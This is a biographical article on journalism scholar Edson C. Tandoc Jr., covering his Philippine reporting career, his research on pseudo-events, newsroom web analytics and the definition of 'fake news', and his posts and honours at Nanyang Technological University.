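# Edson C. Tandoc Jr.: From Philippine Newspaper Reporter to Professor at Nanyang Technological University

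## What did Tandoc study and report on before the doctorate?

Edson C. Tandoc Jr. is a journalism scholar and a professor at the Wee Kim Wee School of Communication and Information (WKWSCI) at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He studies how journalists choose what to publish, what influences those choices and, in later work, how readers judge the news. He was previously a newspaper reporter in the Philippines, and one of his earliest studies was about other Philippine reporters.

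### Gatekeeping and pseudo-events

Gatekeeping is the process by which journalists and their organizations select information and shape it into published news. The idea entered journalism research in 1950, when David Manning White published a case study of one American newspaper editor. White called him "Mr. Gates" and had him note, for a week, why he rejected agency stories. Many of his reasons were matters of personal taste.

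Later researchers found that news selection depends on more than an editor's taste. *Web Analytics, Social Media, and the Journalistic Doxa* (Tandoc, 2013), Tandoc's doctoral dissertation, discusses five levels of influence. For example, whether a congressman's press release about a new bill becomes a story depends on the reporter who opens it (the individual level), on deadlines and the habits of the job (routines), and on what the paper's editors and owners want and can pay for (the organizational level). It also depends on pressure from outside the newsroom, including from the congressman, his rivals, advertisers, and the government (the extra-media level), and on the political order and culture in which the paper operates (the social system).

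A congressman who wants better odds can call a press conference. In *The Image* (1961), the American historian Daniel Boorstin used the term "pseudo-event" for an event staged mainly so that the press will report it. He gave such events four characteristics. First, someone plans them, unlike an earthquake or a train wreck. Second, the planner wants coverage and measures success by how much there is. Third, their relation to the underlying facts is ambiguous, which is part of what makes them interesting, since reporters can spend days on what a politician meant by a statement. Fourth, they tend to make themselves true. In Boorstin's example, a hotel that wants more prestige celebrates its anniversary with a committee of prominent citizens. The celebration presents the hotel as a distinguished institution, and the hotel more or less becomes one once newspapers publish the photographs.

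The banquet really takes place, so a pseudo-event is not a lie, and a reporter who describes it accurately has made no error. Boorstin's complaint was about how news is supplied. He said that newspapers mostly waited for things to happen until the middle of the nineteenth century. The mass press then had to fill its pages every day for readers who expected something interesting, so journalists and the people who wanted their attention took on the job of making the world interesting. In gatekeeping terms, a pseudo-event is an item designed to get through the gate. It happens on schedule, with quotations ready and a good place for the photographer to stand.

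### From the University of the Philippines to the *Inquirer*

Tandoc earned his bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of the Philippines (UP) in 2003, according to the speaker biography that Marichu Lambino posted for a lecture he gave there in 2013. He graduated summa cum laude, which is rare at UP. The university's best grade is 1.0, and The Philippine Star's *UP Diliman to graduate 4,000* (2004) gave the cut-off for the top honor as an average of 1.2. Two of the roughly 4,000 students graduating from the Diliman campus in 2004 met it.

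The evidence for the honor comes from Tandoc's dissertation, his Nanyang Technological University profile, and an author's note in Plaridel, a UP journal. Their wording is so similar that he is probably the source of all three. Still, UP granted the degree, so overstating the honor in its journal would have been risky.

Tandoc wrote his undergraduate thesis about ethics in police reporting, according to a copy of his curriculum vitae that someone reposted on the document-sharing site Scribd. The university biographies do not mention it. The subject was a current concern at Philippine newspapers, including the one that would later hire him. *The State of Media Ethics in the Philippines* (Yambot, 2000), a speech given at a seminar in Kuala Lumpur by Isagani Yambot, publisher of the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*, opened with a case from his own paper. In September 1996 an 11-year-old girl had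 accused a congressman of rape, and the paper printed the questions and answers from an interview with her as part of a three-part series. A newspaper in that position has to weigh the child's privacy, the lack of a court ruling, and the public's interest in an accusation against a powerful man. Police reporters regularly face smaller versions of this problem while depending on the police for most of their information.

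Tandoc then joined the *Inquirer* as a national reporter. The "Vita" at the end of his dissertation gives the paper's circulation as 260,000. *Philippine media coverage of agri-biotech*, drawing on an earlier analysis of the press from 2000 to 2009, lists the *Inquirer*, the *Manila Bulletin* and the *Philippine Star* as the three English-language national dailies with the largest circulations. Politicians therefore had good reason to court the *Inquirer*.

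The reposted CV gives politics as his beat, or regular area of coverage, and lists the 2010 national elections among his assignments. "Life on the Beat", a series of student reports published by the Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility (CMFR), describes some of what a political beat involves. Junette Galagala, who followed reporters at the House of Representatives, heard one of them call the beat "reactionary", meaning that most stories there consist of congressmen's reactions to whatever issue the House has taken up. Congressmen give these reactions because a reporter asks for them or because they see a chance to offer them, which fits Boorstin's idea of a pseudo-event.

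The 2010 presidential campaign involved staging on a much larger scale. Two months in, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) reported that it was shaping up to be the country's most expensive presidential race yet. Six candidates had spent almost 633 million pesos on political advertisements in 60 days, while the monitoring company Nielsen found no advertisements bought by the other three. Benigno Aquino III won on May 10 with 42 percent of the vote, according to Surf Wiki's *2010 Philippine presidential election*.

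Tandoc's CV lists him at the paper from 2003 to 2010, about seven years, but his dissertation, the biography from Lambino and NTU's profile all give six. The most likely explanation is that the six years exclude his master's course in Singapore from 2007 to 2008, for which he may have taken study leave or resigned and later returned. None of the biographies confirms this, and a start late in 2003 would also account for some of the difference. The end date is more certain, because he began his doctorate at the University of Missouri, on a Fulbright scholarship, in August 2010, three months after the election.

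NTU gave him the Media Development Authority Award as the top graduate of its Master of Mass Communication program in 2008. The award was named after the government body that then oversaw Singapore's media industry. The "Book Award" listed in his UP lecture biography is evidently the same prize. According to his CV, again the only source, he also taught part-time at UP from 2008, so for about his last two years in Manila he was both teaching and reporting on politics.

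### The pseudo-events study

For his master's thesis, Tandoc tested Boorstin's idea on the press he worked for. A library record of the thesis, *The pseudo-events paradox* (2010), lists him as main author and the communication scholar Marko Skoric as the other, which in a thesis record usually means the supervisor. The date seems too late for his award as the top graduate of 2008, so 2010 is probably the year the university's repository added the thesis.

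The journal version, *The pseudo-events paradox* (Tandoc and Skoric, 2010), came out in the *Asian Journal of Communication* in March 2010, in the middle of the presidential campaign. Tandoc and Skoric did a content analysis of 2,330 news articles, sorting each by fixed criteria and counting the results, to get a picture of what the papers published. They also surveyed 100 journalists about what they believed they were doing in their work.

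The journalists thought that they dealt with more spontaneous events than staged ones (pseudo-events), and that spontaneous events were more likely to get into print. But in the published articles, pseudo-events outnumbered spontaneous events. Tandoc and Skoric called this mismatch the pseudo-events paradox.

The journalists believed that they came across more spontaneous events than staged ones, and that spontaneous events were more likely to get into the paper. Together, these beliefs imply that spontaneous events should produce more stories. For example, if a reporter comes across 60 spontaneous events and 40 staged ones, and gets half of the spontaneous events but only a quarter of the staged ones into the paper, that makes 30 stories against 10. Other numbers consistent with both beliefs would change the size of the gap but not its direction. In the actual count, however, staged events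 produced more stories. If each event yields about one story, and the surveyed journalists resemble those who wrote the articles, at least one of the beliefs must be wrong.

Either condition could fail. One press conference can produce an announcement today, an opponent's reply tomorrow and an analysis on Sunday, so reporters might be right about the events they encounter and still fill the paper with staged news. Their questionnaire answers may also be skewed, because most journalists would rather think of themselves as covering fires than as collecting press releases.

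Tandoc and Skoric attributed journalists' failure to notice staged events to their working conditions. Reporters have stories to produce, limited means of finding them, and settled habits about where to look and what counts as news. Politicians are the easiest sources to reach, and the journalists surveyed admitted that press conferences, press releases and interviews are the easiest ways to gather material. Politicians know this and supply events that suit reporters' routines. In the thesis, politicians were among the most active stagers of events and were the sources that articles quoted most. In gatekeeping terms, the pressure comes from outside the newsroom, and reporters admit it by following their routines. A reporter who has spent years working this way has no particular reason to see a press conference as staged, because that is where reporters normally get news.

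This account is plausible, and the House beat that Galagala described fits it closely. But the count and the survey can only show that a mismatch exists, not that routine causes the blindness. A study could test that by comparing reporters under different routines, such as those on a daily political beat and investigative reporters who have weeks for a story, to see whether the second group is better at telling staged events from spontaneous ones. Tandoc and Skoric called their study exploratory, which seems right.

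The size of the paradox also depends on how one defines a pseudo-event. Boorstin counted interviews as staged, and they were among the usual methods behind the pseudo-event stories in the thesis. Yet a reporter may ask a mayor for an interview because a typhoon has just flooded the town, and nobody staged the flood. A strict reader of Boorstin would count more such stories as staged than a lenient one would.

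The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal "public sphere", in which citizens reason together about matters of common concern. In the article's largest claim, Tandoc and Skoric argued that in the Philippines this sphere was breaking down into a "pseudo-public sphere", where the staged realities of powerful people crowd public attention and give an illusion of democracy at work. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they measured articles and journalists' opinions, not what citizens came to believe. Philippine readers may well have recognized staged events, possibly better than the reporters did. The narrower finding, that journalists can be wrong about what they mostly publish, doesn't depend on the claim about democracy. It is also more useful, because it shows that asking journalists what they publish is a poor substitute for counting their articles.

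By the time Tandoc did the study, he had spent about four years reporting for a newspaper of the kind that he and Skoric examined, and he went back to reporting afterwards. That experience taught him how a beat works, which an outsider would have needed months to pick up, but it also gave him the habits that the study describes. A few years later, in the closing chapter of his dissertation, he wrote that his background as a journalist might have served as a lens for everything from his interview questions to his reading of the data. He acknowledged that such lenses "can affect what we see", though he thought that they also help one to see clearly. When he interviewed American editors, he deliberately asked questions whose answers seemed obvious to him, and told them in advance that he would, because he wanted their answers rather than his own.

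## What did Tandoc's doctorate at the University of Missouri find?

For his doctorate, Tandoc studied the pressure on journalists from software that shows them, minute by minute, what their readers are clicking on. He found that American online editors let this data guide many of their choices and relied on it most when deciding which stories to take off the homepage. He argued that they used the data because they had come to see the audience as a resource their newsrooms needed to survive. The newsrooms he visited fit that explanation well, but his survey supports only part of it.

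### The Missouri years

Tandoc spent seven semesters at the Missouri School of Journalism, from August 2010 to December 2013. His supervisor was Tim P. Vos, who co-wrote a 2009 book on gatekeeping and later published with Tandoc. The other committee members were Esther Thorson, Stephanie Craft, Amanda Hinnant, David H. Weaver, who was known for his surveys of American journalists, and Steven Osterlind, an outside member who checked the statistics.

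According to the speaker biography that Lambino posted, Tandoc taught news reporting to undergraduates, and introduction to mass media and qualitative research methods to master's students. By January 2013 he had won three top student paper awards. The vita in his dissertation, from the end of that year, gives a total of more than 30 conference papers, including eight that won prizes at meetings of the International Communication Association (ICA) and two other scholarly associations. He probably compiled both totals himself.

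In a 2012 *Philippine Daily Inquirer* column, *The theory that theory doesn't work*, Tandoc defended academic theory to his former readers. He wrote that as a reporter he had heard that what he learned in school was different from how things worked on the beat. He argued that everyone uses theories. Someone who picks a crowded restaurant, for example, assumes that crowds mean good food, and may find out that people go there for the low prices.

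Two theories led Tandoc to expect that the internet would displace older media, so he compared Philippine literacy surveys from 2003 and 2008. Internet use had risen and the use of newspapers and radio had fallen, but television and moviegoing had also risen. He suggested revising the theories to allow that people may shift some of their time and money from one old medium to another that survives. This is a guess, because two surveys of a population can't show how any one person's habits changed. In his dissertation, he also started from a theory and revised it when the data didn't fit.

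### Field, capital and the audience

The idea for the dissertation came from Mike Jenner, also of the journalism school. In *US newsrooms evaluating reporters based on story clicks?*, Jenner and Tandoc (2013) reported on a survey of 114 members of the American Society of News Editors. About 21 percent, or roughly 24 editors, said they used web metrics to evaluate their employees' performance.

Web analytics, the software that records what visitors to a site click on and how long they stay, was by then standard in American newsrooms. Tandoc cites a 2008 survey of 178 editors in which 61 percent checked such figures daily but only 8 percent said the figures influenced editorial decisions. In a 2011 survey of 529 newspaper editors, 49 percent said their newsrooms decided what to cover at least partly on the basis of metrics. Editors had become more willing to admit using the numbers, though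 the size of the change is uncertain because the two surveys asked different questions.

Tandoc wanted to know how this audience feedback was changing what editors published, and why they let it. He argued that gatekeeping researchers had listed many influences on the news but had rarely explained how an influence works on the person making the decision. To explain this, he turned to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used the word "field" for a social space with its own rules, in which people and organizations compete. In the journalistic field, journalists and news organizations compete with, and for, "capital", which is any resource that gives them standing.

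Tandoc concentrated on two kinds of capital. Economic capital is money, or anything a newsroom can turn into money. Symbolic capital is prestige. A newsroom can use either to gain the other. For example, a newspaper may pay for a long investigation in the hope of winning a prize, then advertise the prize to attract subscribers.

His proposed mechanism starts with a threat to capital, as readers abandon the printed paper, advertisers follow them, and the newsroom cuts staff. Editors then come to see the online audience as capital, either because it brings in advertising now or because a loyal following might bring in money later. Analytics software shows them what that audience likes, and they use this data to help choose stories, place them and write headlines.

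The general theory behind this can explain opposite outcomes. Tandoc says that journalists become open to influence when they expect their capital to fall or to rise, so either an advertiser's threatened boycott or a bribe could sway them. But if an editor defies the advertiser, the theory can explain that too, as giving up money for prestige. It therefore needs some way of predicting whether journalists will give in or hold out. Tandoc does mention one helpful case, Nikki Usher's study of Al Jazeera English, where journalists felt free to ignore metrics and funding did not depend on traffic.

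### Inside three newsrooms

Tandoc asked five online newsrooms to let him in, and three agreed on condition of anonymity. Each belonged to a newspaper founded before 1900 and ran one of the 50 largest news sites in the United States. He observed them for about 150 hours between March and May 2013, spending 110 hours in the first, 10 in the second and 30 in the third. He says he interviewed 30 people, though his list of interviewees has 31.

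The second visit was short because his contact there began to suspect him of spying for the competition. He tells the story in "A Researcher's Habitus", a closing chapter named after Bourdieu's term for the outlook people acquire through experience. At the same newsroom, the managing editor warned him not to discuss anything he heard in a meeting, but did not warn a white American intern who joined the group that afternoon.

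Elsewhere, being an outsider helped. The first newsroom's managing editor took him for a "college kid" and explained the analytics software in detail, which was useful because Tandoc had never used it on the job. He had also never done this kind of observation, although he had taught a class on qualitative methods.

The first two steps of Tandoc's mechanism were easy to see. While he was at the first newsroom, the editor-in-chief fired a videographer who had worked there for 23 years, then told the staff that he couldn't promise an end to the layoffs. At the third newsroom, the publisher wanted 10 percent more traffic than the year before. When Tandoc asked an editor there why the numbers mattered, the editor said, "That's revenue. That's money."

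The third step was harder to determine, because what editors said didn't always match what they did. They described a balance between "spinach", the news readers need, and "cotton candy", the news they will click on. The first newsroom's editor-in-chief defined success as good journalism. Yet when people in these newsrooms said a story was "doing well", they meant it was getting traffic. Tandoc had found a similar mismatch in his study of pseudo-events. Angèle Christin also seems to have found one in her study of digital publications in France and the United States, judging by the Nieman Lab headline *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (2014).

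### How a story lost its place

A news website can hold almost any number of stories, but space on its homepage is limited. The third newsroom's homepage had room for 17 main stories and 13 headlines. Editors also had to keep changing the page, because readers who find the same stories each time stop coming back. So whenever editors added a story, they had to choose another to remove, which Tandoc called "de-selection".

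An editor at the second newsroom took down a business story to make room for a sports story that looked certain to draw readers. Chartbeat, a program that reports traffic in real time, then showed that the business story was the eighth most viewed on the site, so the editor put it back and took down a story about a girl who had been shot dead. The editor told Tandoc that if a story got no traction in 20 to 30 minutes, "we usually pull it out."

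The shooting story got past the editor but then lost its place because too few people clicked on it. In the traditional account of gatekeeping, a story that gets past the editor has made it into the news. Newspapers that printed several editions a day also dropped stories between them, so de-selection itself was less new than Tandoc suggests. But editors could now drop a story faster, and could do so based on a count of readers without discussing the story's importance.

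The way the work was organized made this more likely. Section editors met to argue over the printed front page, but usually one person at a time ran the homepage, often while also writing headlines and posting on Twitter. Someone that busy has little time to weigh a shooting against a sports injury, and the traffic figures are already on the screen.

The 20-to-30-minute window comes from a single editor, in the newsroom where Tandoc spent the least time. He saw editors at the other two newsrooms use traffic to move stories, but they also made choices that went against it. When a program at the third newsroom recommended leading the homepage with a lewd celebrity headline, an editor clicked "decline". The first newsroom's managing editor, showing Tandoc how Chartbeat worked, used Facebook to share a story about another shooting and watched its page views climb. Editors can use metrics to find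 important stories that need promotion as well as stories to drop, though Tandoc saw the first use less often.

### What the survey added

To test his theory more widely, Tandoc picked 1,103 online editors at random from a media directory and sent them a questionnaire in September 2013. Only 206 of them, about 19 percent, finished it, though his abstract gives the sample as 276.

He analyzed the answers with structural equation modeling, a statistical method that estimates a whole network of proposed links at once and uses groups of related answers to measure attitudes that no single question captures. The strength of each link is a path coefficient. A coefficient of 0.20 means that editors who score one standard deviation higher on the first measure tend to score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the second, allowing for the other links. These were the main routes to using metrics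 in decisions about content, such as which stories to cover:

| Editors who... | also tend to... | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| see the audience as economic capital | see it as symbolic capital | 0.43 |
| see the audience as symbolic capital | use metrics in content decisions | 0.18 |
| see their market as competitive | use analytics more often | 0.22 |
| use analytics more often | monitor how stories are doing | 0.22 |
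| monitor how stories are doing | use metrics in content decisions | 0.60 |

The first two rows show Tandoc's mechanism. The link he predicted between symbolic capital and content decisions did appear, but it is weak. Multiplying the two coefficients gives about 0.08, so an editor who sees the audience very much in terms of money is only slightly more likely to use metrics in choosing stories. The strongest link, in the last row, is that editors who watch metrics more also use them more, which can be explained without a theory of capital.

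The evidence for the first step of the mechanism was weaker. Tandoc expected editors who saw more competition to be more likely to see the audience as capital, but they weren't. The measure may be at fault, since an editor at the only newspaper in town can fear going out of business without having any competitors. Still, this result means the best evidence for this step comes from three newsrooms.

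The links that did appear are also tentative. Tandoc had not predicted the two largest in the table and added them after seeing the data. And because he surveyed everyone only once, he could only assume the direction of each link. Perhaps editors watch traffic closely because they already use it to choose stories.

On social media, however, seeing the audience as a form of capital, whether money or prestige, did not predict how much editors promoted stories on Facebook and Twitter or how much they engaged with readers there. Tandoc argues that ideas about the audience matter when editors have to weigh their own judgment against something else, which promotion rarely requires. This seems sensible, because an editor with two stories can put only one in a homepage slot but can tweet links to both. He added that reporters, whom he did not survey, might use social media differently.

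Tandoc acknowledged that his newsroom visits depended on the access he was given, that three newsrooms can't represent all newsrooms, and that the survey relied on what editors chose to report about themselves. In "A Researcher's Habitus" he also mentions that many of the editors who wrote to decline the survey said their companies treated information about analytics as proprietary. If those companies were also the keenest users of analytics, the survey understates how much analytics mattered.

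### "Journalism is twerking?"

Tandoc presented the newsroom research to a wider audience in *Journalism is twerking?* (2014), published in the journal *New Media & Society*. Twerking is a provocative, hip-thrusting dance that the singer Miley Cyrus performed at an awards show in August 2013. The next morning, CNN made her performance the top story on its website. With the title, Tandoc joked that journalism, short of money, was dancing for attention too.

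The article has been influential, with 346 citations in the Scopus database according to an undated count on a page at Ewha Womans University in South Korea. Citations show that other researchers found the article useful, but not that they confirmed its findings.

In some later surveys, editors and reporters appear less guided by metrics. *Survey finds newsrooms are monitoring metrics not acting on them* (2016), from Digital Content Next, is similar to what Tandoc's own respondents had said, which was that they used analytics far more often to see which stories were doing well than to decide what to cover. In a small survey that Nieman Lab (2017) reported, 76 percent of reporters disagreed with the statement "I always seek stories that will boost my web metrics", though someone who does so most days could also disagree with "always". Neither survey had a representative sample, and neither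 contradicts what Tandoc saw on the homepage desk, where the decision was about stories that reporters had already written.

Two of the editors Tandoc met compared their analytics dashboards to crack cocaine. Other researchers later returned to newsrooms, including Caitlin Petre, who studied Chartbeat, Gawker Media and *The New York Times* for *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *The Traffic Factories*. She found that people often overlook the emotional side of these dashboards.

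Some newsrooms have since begun measuring subscriptions instead of page views, which gives editors a reason to give a slow story more than half an hour. *Clickbait Crime News* (Ben-Menachem, 2026) describes reporters who learned to resist metrics when managers tied pay to page views, and who kept resisting after the change even though the new figures favored the kind of work they wanted to do. Tandoc saw an early stage of this shift. Senior editors in the newsrooms he studied already said they wanted loyal readers who would register or pay, while the people running the homepage went by clicks.

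## What posts, editorial roles and honors has Tandoc held since joining Nanyang Technological University?

Tandoc joined WKWSCI as an assistant professor in 2014, soon after finishing his doctorate. He became an associate professor in 2018 and was a full professor by the start of 2024. He also ran the school's doctoral program, founded a research center and helped edit two journals. He took on increasingly senior roles in the ICA, the communication researchers' association, which made him a fellow in 2025. Much of this information comes from Tandoc or NTU, though outside organizations confirm several of the main posts.

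### Ranks and duties at the school

An assistant professor at a university with a tenure system, such as Nanyang Technological University (NTU), is usually on probation. After some years, the university either grants tenure, a permanent post that normally comes with promotion to associate professor, or lets the person go. Full professor is the next rank, and reaching it takes more than long service. *Promotion of MSE Faculty Member*, NTU's 2025 announcement of a materials scientist's promotion, ranked a full professorship among the university's highest academic honors and gave the essential requirement as "leadership and excellence in all aspects of scholarly endeavours". That requirement is vague, but it covers more than publications.

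Tandoc himself was promoted to that rank at some point in the two years and a few months after September 2021, since Nanyang Technological University's *Public Presentations* lists him as an associate professor at an event that month.

According to the *About Me* page on his website, Tandoc directed the school's PhD and research master's programs from September 2018 to June 2021 and became Associate Chair for Research in July 2021. An associate chair looks after one area of a school's work on behalf of its head.

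The World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) also lists Tandoc as Deputy Chair on a speaker page from April 2024 or earlier, *Edson C Tandoc Jr*. He may have held the title only briefly, since neither the biography on that page nor his 2025 profile from Nanyang Technological University mentions it. By 2025 he was Associate Chair for Research and Strategy, according to IAMCR's *Local Organising Committee*. He and Jack Qiu, the head of WKWSCI, co-chaired the committee, which organized that year's conference of the International Association for Media and Communication Research in Singapore.

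He is almost certainly still a professor at the school in late 2026, but it is less certain that he is still an associate chair. The headlines in Nanyang Technological University's *Faculty News and Highlights* run to October 2026 and include no change in his posts. But schools publicize prizes more readily than the end of an administrative appointment, and by then he would have held the job for over five years.

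His website also lists two one-year posts outside NTU. He was a visiting professor at Ewha Womans University in South Korea from August 2022 and a non-resident research fellow at the Ateneo School of Government in the Philippines from October 2022. Ewha's research portal includes his articles, which supports the South Korean entry. At NTU, he has taught basic media writing, a compulsory course for the school's first-year students, and qualitative research methods for doctoral students.

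### IN-cube

Tandoc created the Centre for Information Integrity and the Internet (IN-cube) in July 2020. He had been studying fake news in Singapore and had come to see social media and messaging apps as crucial to how both true and false information spreads. According to Nanyang Technological University's *History*, the center grew out of an "Information Integrity Initiative" that he started in August 2018 to bring together his projects on the subject. His model was the Singapore Internet Research Centre, which was part of WKWSCI from 2007 to 2017. Three senior NTU colleagues, including Charles Salmon and May Lwin, then advised him on turning the initiative into a center that would track how people in Singapore get and use information.

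Tandoc gave a broader reason in *Director's Message*, arguing that as the internet becomes more common, people notice it less and there is more need to track how it affects them. He signed the undated message as "Professor", so he was still running the center after his last promotion.

IN-cube did its first fieldwork in December 2020 and opened officially on January 26, 2021. Nanyang Technological University's *Launch of IN-cube* (2021) announced the opening, where researchers presented a national survey of how Singaporeans saw life with COVID-19. The panel included academics from WKWSCI and from NTU's business and computer science schools.

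The center repeated the survey several times. In September 2021 it presented findings from the second wave, on the fatigue people feel after video calls, and a year later it presented early results from the fourth, on scams. Nanyang Technological University describes the survey as longitudinal. If the same people answered each time, researchers can use it to track how individuals change, which they could not do with the literacy surveys in Tandoc's 2012 newspaper column.

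IN-cube's stated aim is to link academics with policymakers, industry and the public. The sessions on video calls and scams did this on a small scale, with first-year WKWSCI students as the audience both times. Other projects had a wider reach. The center partnered with Oxford's Reuters Institute on the Singapore part of the institute's 2021 *Digital News Report*, which covered which news brands people trusted and whether they would pay for news. It has also made a documentary about fake news in Singapore, held a symposium on journalism studies and AI, and set up a fellowship for young content creators in Southeast Asia.

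WKWSCI funds the center, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Centre for Information Integrity and the Internet*. That money probably supports the center itself more than its research, because Tandoc's projects have had substantial outside funding. He lists eight grants that started between 2019 and 2023, totaling about $1.8 million, presumably in Singapore dollars. He doesn't say which ran through IN-cube or how much of each went to his own work.

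The largest grant, about $752,000, came from DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defense research organization, for a study of how information travels on Telegram and shapes views of national issues. WhatsApp awarded about $67,000 for research on making fact-checks on its platform more effective. Both funders have an obvious interest in the findings. There is no sign that either influenced the results, but readers of these studies should know who funded them.

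### Editing two journals

Associate editors do much of the work of deciding what an academic journal publishes. The editor-in-chief sends them manuscripts in their areas, and they manage each one's peer review by other specialists. Their power varies by journal. In its *Call for Nominations*, the International Communication Association said that associate editors of its *Journal of Communication* would choose the reviewers, decide what happens to the manuscript, and write the decision letter to the author. This is gatekeeping, the subject of much of Tandoc's research, although these gatekeepers have expert advice and have to give reasons.

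Tandoc was an associate editor of *Digital Journalism* from January 2018 to the end of 2023, twice as long as the three years he had signed up for. Oscar Westlund, the incoming editor-in-chief, recruited him in 2017, when Tandoc was still an assistant professor with fewer than 500 citations. Westlund had visited NTU that spring to work on a research project, and Tandoc sent him the first draft of their joint article within a week of the visit. The journal's *About this journal* page now lists Tandoc as an honorary board member, so his 2025 NTU profile, which still called him an associate editor, was out of date.

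The journal was growing quickly when he arrived. By September 2018 it had received 50 percent more submissions than in the previous year, and it published 73 peer-reviewed articles in 2018. Submissions had risen every year since the journal began in 2013, so the growth was not all due to the new team. The associate editors handled manuscripts, reviewed proposals for special issues and helped pick the journal's nominee for an annual article prize.

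Tandoc also edited a 2019 special issue on defining their field with Scott Eldridge II, Kristy Hess and Westlund. It later became a book. In the introduction, *Digital Journalism (Studies)*, the editors explained that they wanted to take stock of what the journal had published since 2013 and to launch the "conceptual article", a short format that defines one concept and uses it to discuss current and future research.

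The four also wrote an article for the issue, *Navigating the Scholarly Terrain*. They asked what digital journalism is and what digital journalism *studies* is, which are separate questions because scholars can study a subject without agreeing on its boundaries. They proposed a "compass" for placing research by how far it deals with the digital or with journalism, and with change or continuity. *Digital Journalism* still uses the compass to describe its scope, but Westlund is still editor-in-chief, so this is little evidence of what other scholars think of it. The article's 72 citations in Scopus are better evidence that people outside the team found it useful.

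Tandoc's NTU profile lists the post of associate editor at *Human Communication Research*, one of the ICA's journals, but gives no dates. An associate editor there oversees reviewing in a few specialties and helps authors improve their papers, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Catalina Toma appointed Associate Editor at Human Communication Research*, which describes another scholar's appointment.

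The profile lists both editorships in one sentence, which NTU or Tandoc probably wrote before the end of 2023, when the *Digital Journalism* part stopped being true. If so, he was already an editor at *Human Communication Research* under its previous leadership. Winson Peng became that journal's editor-in-chief in January 2025, an appointment covered in Michigan State University's *Winson Peng named editor-in-chief of prestigious communication journal*, and still held the post in 2026. New editors often choose their own associates, so Tandoc may well have left by the time Peng took over.

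### The ICA and the fellowship

The ICA has divisions for different subjects, and each division elects its own officers. In Nanyang Technological University's *Celebrating Prof Edson Tandoc’s ICA Fellowship and His Path to Recognition* (2025), Tandoc says that the Journalism Studies Division elected him secretary and later vice chair, and that he then "stepped up as Chair".

He was vice chair by April 2024, and IAMCR called him the incoming chair in its list for the 2025 conference. In another ICA division, the vice chair becomes chair after two years and serves two more, according to UNC Charlotte's *Jiang Elected Vice Chair within ICA*. If Journalism Studies works the same way, Tandoc became chair at the ICA's Denver conference in June 2025 and will remain chair until the 2027 conference.

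Tandoc became a fellow of the International Communication Association (ICA) that same month, one of 27 admitted that year. ICA members nominate candidates, and the main criterion is a documented record of scholarly achievement, according to the association's *Congratulations ICA Fellows Class of 2024* (2024). Tim Vos, Tandoc's supervisor at Missouri, had become a fellow in 2023, according to Michigan State University's *Turner and Vos named International Communication Association Fellows*.

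NTU says that only 5.8 percent of ICA members are fellows. The share must be higher among full professors like Tandoc, because the members include graduate students and new lecturers who have not had time to build the record a fellow needs. The fellowship is still the most significant honor of his career so far, and unlike his promotions, it came from outside his university.

His university did help, however. Tandoc said that he had never imagined being considered, and that three ICA fellows at WKWSCI, May Lwin, Jack Qiu and Ang Peng Hwa, thought he deserved a nomination. Lwin headed the school when Tandoc founded IN-cube, and Qiu headed it in 2025. They knew his work well and had reason to want another fellow on the staff. Tandoc also thanked Salmon and Rich Ling as mentors.

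Tandoc described his offices in the Journalism Studies Division as an important stepping stone to the fellowship. Holding office is not the main criterion, so if they helped, they probably did so by making his work better known and introducing him to the mentors and collaborators he says he met through the ICA.

He told Nanyang Technological University that he saw the title as a responsibility as well as an honor, particularly for promoting inclusion and "representing our Asian community". He had some experience of this from *Digital Journalism*. When he joined its team in 2018, the journal enlarged its editorial board to bring in more scholars from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Australia. When he left six years later, the editors still listed the diversity of the board and of the journal's research among the problems to work on.

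## With whom has Tandoc done research, and what did it find?

Tandoc wrote his best-known article, a study of what scholars mean by "fake news", with Richard Ling, a colleague at WKWSCI, and Zheng Wei Lim. He and Ling also studied how people in Singapore check doubtful news, and found that most ignore false posts instead of correcting them. He later worked with computer scientists to study conspiracy theories on the messaging app Telegram. He has also worked for years with Bruno Takahashi on Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in November 2013, and with Patrick Ferrucci and Ryan Thomas on audience metrics, the subject of his dissertation.

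### Richard Ling and the meaning of "fake news"

Ling is an American sociologist who studies how mobile phones change everyday life. He lived for many years in Norway, where he worked as a researcher for the telecommunications company Telenor. He and Birgitte Yttri described "micro-coordination", in which people with phones adjust their plans on the way instead of fixing a time and place in advance. He has also argued that phones strengthen the ties within small groups of friends and relatives.

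Ling held an endowed chair at NTU until 2021, so he and Tandoc were colleagues for about seven years. Tandoc told NTU in 2025 that Ling and Charles Salmon had been "very inspiring mentors" since he joined the school. Tandoc's knowledge of how journalists choose news also complemented Ling's knowledge of how small groups talk, since both are relevant to studying dubious stories in family chats.

In *Defining “Fake News”* (2017), Tandoc, Lim and Ling reviewed 34 academic articles from 2003 to 2017 that used the term. They searched Google Scholar and a library database for the phrase, so they would have missed studies that called false news something else. Most of the articles were about the United States.

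By 2017, most people used "fake news" for invented stories that spread on social media, and some politicians used it for accurate reporting they disliked. Scholars had often meant something milder. The most common meaning in the 34 articles was satire, such as the American comedy program *The Daily Show*. Tandoc and his co-authors found six meanings in all and placed them on two dimensions. The first is how far the content relies on facts, and the second is how far its author intends to deceive. Both are continuous scales, but the article simplifies them to high and low:

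| Type | Example | Factual basis | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | *The Daily Show* joking about real events | High | Low |
| Parody | An invented story in *The Onion*, a humor site | Low | Low |
| Fabrication | The story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump | Low | High |
| Manipulation | A picture of waves battering the Statue of Liberty, made from a Hurricane Sandy photo and a disaster film | High | High |
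| Advertising | A *New York Times* feature on women in prison that promoted a television series | High | High |
| Propaganda | Political stories on Russia's Channel One | High | High |

The second dimension covers only the author's immediate intention. During the 2016 American election, some people in Macedonia invented political stories for the advertising money. They may not have cared who won, but they needed readers to believe the stories, so their work counts as fabrication, like a partisan's hoax. Setting aside ultimate motives makes the scheme easier to use, because researchers can rarely find out what those motives were.

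Some of the placements are questionable, though. Three of the six types are rated high on both dimensions, so the scheme can't distinguish an advertisement from propaganda. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the author wanted money or political influence, which Tandoc and colleagues discuss but leave out of the scheme. Channel One is an awkward example of content with a high factual basis, since the study they cite found that it had published untrue stories. The *New York Times* feature had a banner identifying it as a paid post. If an open disclaimer excuses satire, it should at least partly excuse the feature too, even if a banner is easier to miss than a studio audience's laughter.

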